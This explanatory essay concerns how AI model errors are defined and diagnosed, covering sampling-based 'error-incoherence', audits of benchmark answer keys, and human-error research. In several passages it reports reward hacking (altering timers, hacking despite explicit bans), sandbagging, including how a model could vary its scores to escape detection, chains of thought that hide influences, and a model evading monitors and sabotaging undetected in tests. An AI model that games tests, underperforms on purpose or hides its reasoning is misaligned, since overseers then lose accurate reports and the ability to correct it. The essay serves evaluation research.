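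- Designers should choose training data carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks, update the model and warn users.
- Companies that fine-tune the model or offer it to the public have duties that depend on their part in producing it.
- Users should take reasonable steps to check an accusation before they publish it.

These duties do not depend on the model's intentions, but they do not define an error in its output either. Suppose the designers and the host company took every reasonable precaution, and a user published the invented crimes without checking them. The user may be liable and the companies may not be, but the list of crimes was false as soon as the model wrote it. An evaluator can therefore count it as an error without deciding whether anyone was negligent.

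Gervais and Nay object to what they call "metaphysical denial", the view that a system without mental states cannot have intentions for legal purposes, so responsibility must always lead back to a human. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example. Gervais and Nay argue that legal intent was never simply a description of someone's mental state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man claimed he was joking when he signed a contract to sell his farm, but the court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore ask when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) similarly proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems.

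Ayres and Balkin disagree with Gervais and Nay mainly over whether to describe an intention ascribed to an AI system as the system's own. Ayres and Balkin would still let courts ascribe intentions to AI programs where necessary, and Gervais and Nay would still hold human principals responsible and refuse to make AI systems legal persons.

An evaluator should be wary of borrowing either kind of legal intention. Ayres and Balkin cite a rule under which people who know that a result is substantially certain count as having desired it. Under that rule Bob intended to destroy Alice's car, but under Ward and colleagues' definition he did not. Ayres and Balkin would also presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Developers can foresee that a language model will sometimes invent facts. If evaluators applied the presumption, the model would count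 as having intended the invented crimes, so they would not be errors under an intention-based definition. The presumption helps decide who should pay for harm, but it would exclude from an error count the failures that developers had most reason to expect.

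## Telling kinds of failure apart without reading intentions

Sorting errors into slips, mistakes and violations helps an investigator choose a remedy. AI developers face similar choices. Running the model again may correct one failure, while another will recur until someone retrains the model or changes its instructions. Developers can't look up what a model intended, but they can run experiments on it that nobody could run on a person.

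### Repeating the task

The simplest experiment is to give the model the same task many times. A failure that varies between runs resembles a slip, because someone who slips usually gets the same thing right on other occasions. A failure that recurs in the same form resembles a mistake, because someone with a bad plan fails whenever they follow it. People remember their earlier attempts, which would spoil the comparison, but a model can start each run without that memory.

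Suppose two models each work out 17 × 24 ten times, and each gives the right answer, 408, twice. Model A answers 398 in the other eight runs, while model B gives eight different wrong answers. Both have an error rate of 80%, but they need different treatment. Taking the most common of the ten answers gives the right result for model B, because 408 appears twice and each wrong answer appears once. For model A it gives 398, and more runs would probably not change that.

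Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this difference into a measurement. They used the bias-variance decomposition, a statistical method that splits error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

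error-incoherence = variance / error

At 0, the model's answers never vary, so any error is the same every time. At 1, all of the error comes from inconsistency.

One version of the calculation uses the Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy. Each possible answer gets a 1 if the model chooses it and a 0 if not, and the error in a run is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the correct ones. A run with a wrong answer has an error of 2, because the correct answer gets a 0 instead of a 1 and the chosen answer gets a 1 instead of a 0. With eight wrong answers in ten, both models have an average error of 1.6.

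Model A's average is 0.2 for 408 and 0.8 for 398, so its bias² is (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8², or 1.28. Model B's average is 0.2 for 408 and 0.1 for each of the eight wrong answers, so its bias² is (1 − 0.2)² + 8 × 0.1², or 0.72. The rest of each model's error is variance.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 398, eight times | Eight different numbers |
| Error | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Bias² | 1.28 | 0.72 |
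| Variance | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Model A's wrong answers are identical, but its error-incoherence is above zero because it also gave the right answer twice. Whenever all of a model's wrong answers to a question are the same, this version of the measure equals its share of right answers. If model A improved and answered 398 in only one run out of ten, its error-incoherence would rise to 0.9. A high value can therefore mean that the errors are varied or that they are rare. An evaluator who wants to know whether the errors have a common cause should also compare the wrong answers with one another.

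### What the experiments found

In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. Newer models may behave differently. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. The models usually attempted each task at least 30 times.

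For the coding problems, the researchers recorded which automated tests the model's code passed in each run. Error-incoherence here is the average chance that a test the code failed in one run would pass in another. But two runs with quite different bugs count as the same failure if they fail the same tests.

Across the tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so the researchers also split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but this effect was much smaller.

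*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation for the split by length. A short argument may justify only one or two of the possible answers to a question, while a longer one could justify more. The extra variation would then come from the questions rather than from the models. This objection weakens the claim about why errors vary, but a developer can still find out which errors vary by running the model repeatedly.

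The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally consistent or less so, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent.

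LessWrong user RobertM argues in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the paper's experiments. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, but that the link between longer tasks and incoherent errors is extremely robust. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between model size and coherence as inconsistent. An evaluator should therefore measure how consistent a new model's errors are rather than infer this from its size.

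Combining several answers reduced the variation, as it did for model B. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging works for answers to questions, but an agent often can't undo an action, such as deleting a folder, and try another.

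Repeated runs can also prevent a hasty conclusion about a model's goals. In an example from Hägele and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers across repeated runs of a question about being disconnected. A grader who saw only one run might have inferred a settled attitude to shutdown that the other runs did not support. They chose the example because its variance was among the highest, so it does not show how often answers switch like this.

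### When a slip recurs and a mistake varies

Human slips can be quite regular. Norman drove home instead of to the fish store out of habit, and he could easily do the same on his next trip. Suppose a model is given a famous riddle with one detail changed, and it gives the famous answer in every run. Repeated sampling would classify this as a mistake, although it looks more like Norman's slip. The evaluator could point out the changed detail and run the riddle again. If the model then answers correctly, it can solve the riddle, and the familiar version probably caused the error.

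Ignorance can also produce varied answers, because someone who knows nothing about a subject may guess differently each time. A model that chooses each of four options in about a quarter of its runs is probably guessing too, even though it is right a quarter of the time. Its error-incoherence under the Brier score would be 0.5, close to model B's. Taking a vote across its runs would not help, because the right answer has no lead over the others.

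The pattern of failures also depends on the harness. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, a model takes the most likely word at each step, so its runs will be nearly identical and almost every failure will recur. Raising the temperature could make the same model's failures look more like slips. For their multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt, which shows the pattern more fully than varying the random choices alone.

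RobertM mainly objects that this statistical measure has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. In the comments on the critique, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

Bias can also come from a lack of ability. The smaller networks in the step-by-step experiment had no other target, but they consistently missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path to it. A recurring failure may therefore reflect weak skills, a false belief or a wrong goal, and an evaluator cannot tell which by measuring bias.

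Researchers had seen agents competently pursue the wrong goal before language-model agents became common. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it had learned to pursue something else, even though its designers had rewarded the right thing. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. To separate such cases from badly chosen rewards, Hägele and colleagues suggest splitting bias into two parts. The first is the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what the designers wanted. The CoinRun agent shows the first gap, and the cleaning robot that closes its eyes shows the second. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no significant gap of the second kind, so their results do not measure it. They also worry that this second gap would come to dominate the errors of very capable models trained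 on poorly chosen rewards.

### Lost information

Reason separates lapses of memory from other slips, and there may be a way to test for similar lapses in models. An agent may receive an important instruction at the start of a long task and, 200 steps later, act as if it had never seen it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests repeating the relevant information just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, the original failure resembled a lapse.

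For failures in which the agent never had the information, the post also proposes giving it an explicit chance to ask a question or look something up. If the agent uses this chance and avoids the harmful action, it was able to handle the danger but had not looked for it. If the failure persists after both changes, the agent had what it needed and still chose badly.

Its author expects lapse-like failures to account for most of the incoherence that Hägele and colleagues measured, but reports no results. The test also needs a control, because a reminder adds emphasis as well as information, and a reminder about anything might make an agent more cautious. Suppose an agent deletes protected files in 30 runs out of 100. If a reminder that the files are protected reduces this to 3, and an equally prominent reminder about file names only reduces it to 29, lost information is a plausible cause. If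 both reminders reduce it to 3, the agent probably needed only a prompt to slow down.

### Whether the model knew the rule

A person has to know a rule to commit a violation, and an evaluator can at least test whether a model knows the rule. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program run faster, and the agent alters the timer to report a shorter time. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing the task. It could be a mistake, if the agent treated the reported time as the whole goal, or it could resemble a violation, if the agent knew it wasn't allowed to alter the timer.

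An evaluator can describe the situation to the model in a new conversation and ask whether altering the timer would be acceptable. If the model says yes, it probably misunderstood the task. If it correctly explains that the user wants a faster program, it is less likely to have altered the timer out of ignorance of the rule. The evaluator can also ask the model, at the end of the original run, whether the user would have wanted what it did.

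These answers need to be compared with answers from honest runs, because a model may apologise simply because a question sounds suspicious. Suppose a model answers "no" after nine out of ten runs in which it altered the timer. This is informative if it answers "yes" after nine out of ten honest runs. If it also answers "no" after eight out of ten honest runs, its answers mostly reflect how it reacts to being challenged.

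Asking a model questions also tests only what it can state. A nurse who forgets a dose can still recite the schedule afterwards, but that doesn't make her lapse a violation. A language model has read many rules and may be able to state one that had no effect on its earlier behaviour.

A stronger test is to state the rule in the task and rerun it. If a ban on altering the timer cuts hacking from 40 runs in 100 to 2, the original instructions were probably unclear. If it cuts hacking only to 35, better instructions are unlikely to solve the problem.

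*Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* provides some evidence of this stronger kind. It tested five models from 2024 and 2025 in scenarios that included a chess game, two about shutting a model down, and one adapted from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of AI research tasks. OpenAI's o3 hacked by far the most, often even when instructed not to. According to the report, this is consistent with earlier findings from METR and Palisade, another research organisation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the results from a single prompt and was also one of the models tested, so the ranking needs confirmation from an independent grader.

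Of the cases compared here, hacking despite an explicit ban most closely resembles a violation, and it is hard to explain as ignorance. Still, the agent may have lost track of the ban during a long run, or it may have given more weight to another instruction, such as an order to get the best possible score. The evaluator can test the first explanation by repeating the ban just before the decision, and the second by removing the competing instruction.

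The likely cause also differs between people and models. Some of the workers Reason describes break rules to meet their targets, but a model may hack because training rewarded it for high scores however it got them. In that case the developer may have taught the behaviour by accident, and correcting the rewards would be more likely to work than repeating the rule.

### Written reasoning as evidence of a plan

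Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This seems to provide the direct evidence of a plan that the other tests lack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a strategy for cheating by skipping the tests of its code. If such a strategy appears before the agent carries it out, an investigator has good grounds for ruling out a slip.

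Researchers have measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that affected its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that favours one option. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions that influence, and call the reasoning faithful if it does.

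*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. An investigator who relied on the Claude model's reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in three cases out of four. When training increased the models' use of hints to earn rewards, a form of reward hacking, they mentioned using them in less than 2% of cases.

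Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. In 41,832 runs, he found 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. The models' faithfulness, meaning how often they acknowledged these hints, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and their training and family predicted it better than their size did. It also varied by kind of hint. Models acknowledged 53.9% of influential hints that appealed to someone's opinion and 35.5% of those that drew on consistency with an earlier answer.

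A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers, so a grader who reads only the final answer will miss most of the evidence. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it when they answer. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

The percentages also depend on how the cases are marked. In earlier work, Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, some methods agreed little more often than they would have by chance. Small differences between models in such studies are therefore weak evidence that one model is more faithful than another.

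A hint is also easy to use. A model can pick option B without any visible reasoning, but it would struggle to carry out a complicated plan that way. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. So a clean chain of thought is fairly good evidence against sabotage that would require many steps of planning, but much weaker evidence that the model took no simple shortcut.

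Even this advantage may shrink as models gain more control over what they write. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes went undetected while carrying out sabotage that the testers had requested.

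OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what the model can do under instruction, but not that it conceals plans in normal use. OpenAI also reports that it found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. All of these are the developer's own findings. Still, the test results mean that the absence of a plan from Astra's written reasoning is weaker evidence that no plan existed than it was for Sol.

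Developers could also damage this evidence through training. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about reward hacking led them to hide undesirable behaviour. A developer who treated every suspicious sentence as an error to train away might remove signs of cheating from the model's reasoning without reducing the cheating.

### Deliberate failure

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is also a problem for repeated sampling. Sohl-Dickstein argues that a hidden goal would show up as bias, because the model would consistently achieve a specific outcome its developers did not want. This is right if the evaluator measures that outcome. But suppose a model aims for 60% on a 100-question test and chooses different questions to get wrong each time. Its answers to any one question would vary between runs, so its errors would look like slips, but its total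 score would hardly change.

An evaluator could look for sandbagging by comparing a model's totals across several 100-question tests. If the model gets each question right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, its total will usually fall between about 50 and 70, so totals of 60, 60, 61 and 60 would be suspiciously steady. A careful sandbagger could also vary its total, so a normal spread would not rule out deliberate failure.

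### Explaining a single run

Reason's labels apply to individual acts, but repeated sampling shows how a model performs on a task over many runs. If an agent fails in 5 runs out of 100, then as a group the five failures look like slips, but one might come from a misread file and another from a poor choice of tool. Someone investigating a real incident usually wants to explain one particular run.

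Ezell and colleagues sort agent failures into four categories. An agent may fail to notice an input, fail to understand what it means for the task, choose a poor course of action, or carry out that action badly. They stress that the categories describe visible flaws in behaviour and do not imply a human-like mental state. They treat each category as a hypothesis to check against records such as the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions.

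One of their examples is an agent that adds payments to a website. If it builds a function the website already has, it may have overlooked the existing one. If it forgets to bill subscribers every month, it may have misunderstood what a subscription is. An investigator can test the first explanation by restoring the website to its earlier state, pointing out the existing function and running the agent again. If the agent still builds a duplicate, overlooking the original probably wasn't the cause.

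## Who sets the standard, and what happens when it is wrong

An investigator who asks why an agent failed assumes that the grader was right to fail it. Sometimes the model's answer is correct and the reference answer is wrong. Other questions have several defensible answers, and competent judges disagree about which to accept. If the grader applies a standard-based definition mechanically, both cases count as model errors.

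### Five mishaps and 307 physicians

*What do family physicians consider an error?* compared definitions of medical error and tested how far competent judges agree. The researchers found 25 definitions in the medical literature. Some required harm or a risk of harm, and others considered only the process of care. One counted any unintended event that could have harmed a patient, "no matter how seemingly trivial or commonplace", while another counted only failures to meet a realistic expectation.

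The researchers then wrote five scenarios about medical tests and asked physicians whether "an error or mistake" had occurred, without defining either word. They posted the survey to a random sample of 1,000 members of the American Academy of Family Physicians and received 284 usable replies. They also emailed 25 family physicians known for their work on medical error, and 23 replied.

| Scenario | Members who saw an error | Experts who saw an error |
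|---|---|---|
| A physician writes "normal, file" on an abnormal thyroid result | 100% | 100% |
| A physician orders liver tests, receives normal cholesterol results instead and approves them; the patient has hepatitis | 87% | 100% |
| A nurse phones a patient about high blood sugar and gets no answer; eight months later the level is far higher | 87% | 96% |
| A patient comes to discuss a scan, and the office cannot find the results | 62% | 74% |
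| An assistant drops a tube of blood, and the patient has to give another sample | 47% | 57% |

According to *What do family physicians consider an error?*, all five scenarios fit the Institute of Medicine's definition, because in each one a planned action failed or the plan was wrong. If a clinic had one mishap of each kind, the average member would report 3.8 errors and the average expert 4.3, though all five would count as errors under the definition.

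The researchers suggest that three features made physicians more likely to see an error: known harm, a rare event, and one person who was clearly responsible. About one in seven could not decide whether the missing scan was an error, perhaps because the scenario did not reveal whether the patient came to harm. But the researchers drew these features from the same five scenarios, which differ in several ways, so the survey cannot show how much each feature mattered. The broken tube is a poor fit for the third feature, because one assistant clearly dropped it, yet fewer physicians saw an error there than in any other scenario. The percentages for members are also rough, because their response rate was low.

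One of the 25 definitions counts an act as an error if "skilled and knowledgeable peers" would have judged it wrong at the time, whatever the consequences. Whether the broken tube counts as an error would then depend on which peers the hospital asked, because 50% of the members said there was no error and 47% said there was, while most of the experts saw one.

### What wrong reference answers do to a score

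Most benchmarks have an answer key with one reference answer per question, so someone who sees only the score can't tell where people disagree about the right answer. Keys also contain mistakes, and even a small share of wrong reference answers can account for most of a strong model's apparent errors.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and 50 of its reference answers (5%) are wrong. A model answers 98% of the questions correctly and never gives the same wrong answer as the key. On the 950 questions with correct reference answers, it makes 19 errors. On the other 50, the grader marks all its answers wrong.

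measured error = (19 + 50) / 1,000 = 6.9%

The model's true error rate is 2%. In 49 of the 69 failed runs, the model's answer was right. More generally, if *w* is the share of reference answers that are wrong and *e* is the model's true error rate, the measured rate is *w* + (1 − *w*) × *e*.

If 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, mentions that wrong reference answers limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU, a test of knowledge in Arabic, to about 96%.

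Wrong reference answers can also raise a model's score. Suppose a second model was trained on the test and its key. It answers 96% of the 950 sound questions correctly and repeats the key's wrong answer on the other 50. It scores (912 + 50) / 1,000, or 96.2%, although only 91.2% of its answers are right. The first model is right 98% of the time but scores 93.1%, so the test ranks the less accurate model higher.

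### Audits of the benchmarks

Researchers were finding such mistakes well before the current models. *Jais 3* cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) examined MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was then a standard measure of language models. Fourteen experts checked 100 random questions from each subject for unclear wording in the question or options, wrong reference answers, and questions with no correct option or several. They found faults in more than 9% of the sample, including 57% of the virology questions, and estimated a rate of 6.49% for the whole exam.

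Removing the faulty questions changed the rankings. In virology, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model moved from 16th place to a tie for first, though the earlier ranking included more models. The old ranking was unreliable, but the new one was not much better, because only 43 sound virology questions remained. The ten models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 86% and 93% on them, a difference of about three questions.

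#### Coding

Recent audits report much higher rates, partly because the auditors looked where models had failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. OpenAI selected these 138 because its model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that an engineer flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

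In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

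OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The overall rate could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362. These faults remained even though three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to select the 500.

METR found that the tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 issues. This and OpenAI's finding can both hold, because a solution can fail an unfair test and also be wrong. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests and descriptions were fair, while METR's maintainers judged whether particular rejected solutions were good.

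OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Researchers assisted by AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the 731), while a separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. The tasks the filter did not flag did not get this closer review, so any faults among them would raise the figure. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports an audit of the full set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

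Unlike the other estimate, OpenAI's includes tasks whose tests are so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. Such tests hide a model's errors instead of adding false ones. Weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review.

The best models had already passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% are broken, models must have passed some of the broken ones, which they could do because the tests were weak or by relying on memory. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's chain of thought included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and the model correctly guessed which version of the software had introduced it.

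#### Mathematics, physics and medicine

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes the resulting June revision, which addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Unlike OpenAI's 59.4%, the 42% is a share of the whole benchmark. Very hard questions are probably more likely to have wrong answer keys, because few people can check them.

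*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the audit that most clearly separates the sources of apparent error. Physics professors and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. For four of these, they reviewed only questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. The audit covered 308 cases originally counted as errors.

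| Source of the apparent error | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty question or reference answer | 194 | 63% |
| A grader that rejected a correct answer | 95 | 31% |
| The model | 19 | 6% |

In one case the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the reference answer was (√6/18)P. The two expressions are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit. One of the faulty questions did not specify which of two conventions to use, and the conventions give energies that differ by a factor of four.

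After auditors removed 86 faulty questions from a set of 202 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Its number of correct answers fell slightly, from about 96 to about 91, so the score rose because there were fewer questions, not because the grader accepted more answers. Removing the faulty questions was reasonable, but the auditors had looked for faults only among questions that this model got wrong. A faulty question that only a rival got wrong would have stayed in the test. This may be one reason why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 went from almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol to three points behind, although chance could also explain a gap of that size.

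CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter physics, gives better evidence, because the auditors repaired 29 of its 50 questions and removed only one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grader. Some repairs added information to the question, so the two scores are still not strictly comparable, as Ansari and colleagues acknowledge.

Auditors who check only the questions that models fail will miss wrong reference answers that models match. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of twelve models on medical questions, partly addressed this. Its auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 612 reference answers: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that every model had missed, and a random 60 that every model had answered correctly. The auditor saw the reference answers but none of the models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the reference answers, re-examined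 the auditor's 136 objections and upheld 125.

Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. One model's error rate fell by nearly a quarter, from 13.2% to 10.1%. A faulty answer key can therefore badly distort error rates and still produce a usable ranking.

A model used as the auditor may share the misconceptions of the models that took the test. The study does at least show that agreement among models is not enough to overturn an answer key. On 94 of the questions that every model missed, at least eight of the twelve gave the same alternative answer. The objections to the key survived in 59 of these cases but not in the other 35.

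Repairing questions automatically is riskier still. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes how three models rewrote badly written questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automated check found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions.

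### When several answers are valid

Auditors can correct an answer key only if the question has a right answer. People who label data often disagree for good reasons, which researchers call human label variation. Researchers use "annotation error" for labels assigned for invalid reasons, such as a misreading or a misplaced click. In a table of results, both appear only as a label that differs from the others.

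*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates labelling errors from legitimate disagreement between annotators. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether a statement follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences, giving more than one label if they wished, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

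One premise was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators compared it with the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the statement followed from the premise, one thought it contradicted the premise, and two chose neither. On review, all four rejected the explanation for "follows", including the person who wrote it. The annotator who had chosen "contradicts" also withdrew that label, but two of the other three thought the explanation for it made sense. Only "neither" is therefore kept if annotators judge their own labels, but "contradicts" is also kept if their peers judge them.

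The annotators gave the 500 pairs an average of 1.76 different labels each, or 878 in total. Self-review removed 129 as errors, which left 1.50 per pair. Peer review left 1.28. Both kinds of disagreement were therefore common, but ordinary data would probably contain less of each, because the researchers drew the sentences from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

Self-review is close to an intention-based definition because it compares a label with what the annotator believes on reflection, and it has the same weakness. An annotator who misunderstands the instructions during both labeling and review will confirm a wrong label. Reading three other explanations may also lead an annotator to abandon a defensible label.

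Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these labels under two standards of error in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous sentences as on others. The odds were about a third lower on ambiguous sentences when they counted only labels that the annotators who gave them later rejected. The ninefold figure is partly a result of the method, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous sentences. Even so, an evaluator who wanted to remove the questions with the most labelling errors would choose different ones under the two standards.

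### How to score a disputed question

The usual solution is a majority vote. It takes little effort, gives every question one answer, and removes many careless mistakes. If three annotators are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 97.2% of the time. The calculation fails if they all misread the same confusing sentence. A vote also treats a split of 51 to 49 like a unanimous verdict, and *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a growing literature arguing that this discards meaningful information. The result also depends on who votes. A model that agreed with most of the experts about the broken blood tube would be marked wrong if the answer key were based on the members' votes.

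An evaluator can instead accept several answers. This suits questions like those in MMLU that had more than one correct option, and it avoids penalising a model for a reading that informed people share. However, it makes guessing easier. A model that picks one of the three inference labels at random will match a single accepted label a third of the time. That rises to half the time with the 1.50 labels per pair that survived self-review, and to 43% with the 1.28 that survived peer review. Somebody also has to decide which answers are valid, and the newspaper example shows that authors and peers can disagree. All accepted answers then earn equal credit, even if one is the obvious reading and another is a reading that one person in a hundred would choose.

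The remaining option is to keep the whole distribution of judgements. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose "follows" and 40 choose "neither". An answer key based on the majority gives full marks to a model that is certain of "follows" and to one that gives it a 60% probability. Comparing the models with the distribution would favour the second, because its uncertainty matches the people's. In experiments reported in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), models trained on such distributions matched human judgements more closely on items where people disagreed. The paper warns that training on single labels may make models confident even where people disagree.

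A good distribution needs many labels, however. One project collected 100 for each of about 3,000 questions. With only four annotators, a single careless label changes the distribution by 25 percentage points. A distribution also includes mistakes unless someone removes them first. In the newspaper example, the label "follows" would have kept a quarter of the weight, though the annotator who gave it rejected it. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects more fundamentally that such scores measure how well a model's probabilities match people's judgements, not how good its decisions are. For example, an agent that assigns a 60% probability to a folder being safe to delete still has to delete it or keep it.

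*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam separates questions into verified, revised and uncertain ones. This keeps disputed answers from inflating the error count, but a test without the uncertain questions shows little about how a model handles ambiguous requests, which users often make.

Chew and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a single answer is reasonable for a given task. They have annotators judge one another's labels, as in the newspaper example, and then estimate where the disagreement comes from. If most of it comes from questions that confuse everyone, the annotators are probably all looking for the same answer, and a single answer key makes sense. If some annotators consistently accept each other's labels and reject other people's, they are probably applying different standards, as when two people set different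 thresholds for an offensive remark. The method can detect whether annotators share a standard, but not whether the standard is right. If all the annotators believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, they would agree, and a model that answered "Canberra" would be marked wrong.

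## Whether the error belongs to the model or the system around it

Even when the reference answer is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model may not be the part that most needs fixing. The harness may have cut off a file the model needed, or the instructions may have been ambiguous. Calling the result a "model error" blames one component for something the whole system produced. Safety researchers have debated the same objection to the term "human error" for decades.

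### Pilots and cockpits

B-17 pilots were raising their wheels instead of their flaps, and Chapanis stopped this by changing the switches rather than the pilots. Read and colleagues add that the two switches were easier to confuse because pilots used them one after the other during landing.

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones extended this work to other cockpit controls. They put "pilot errors" in quotation marks because they traced many of these errors to the design of the cockpit. Nearly all air force pilots, whatever their experience or skill, reported sometimes making errors with the controls. Fitts and Jones concluded that designing and placing the controls to suit people would substantially reduce errors and accidents.

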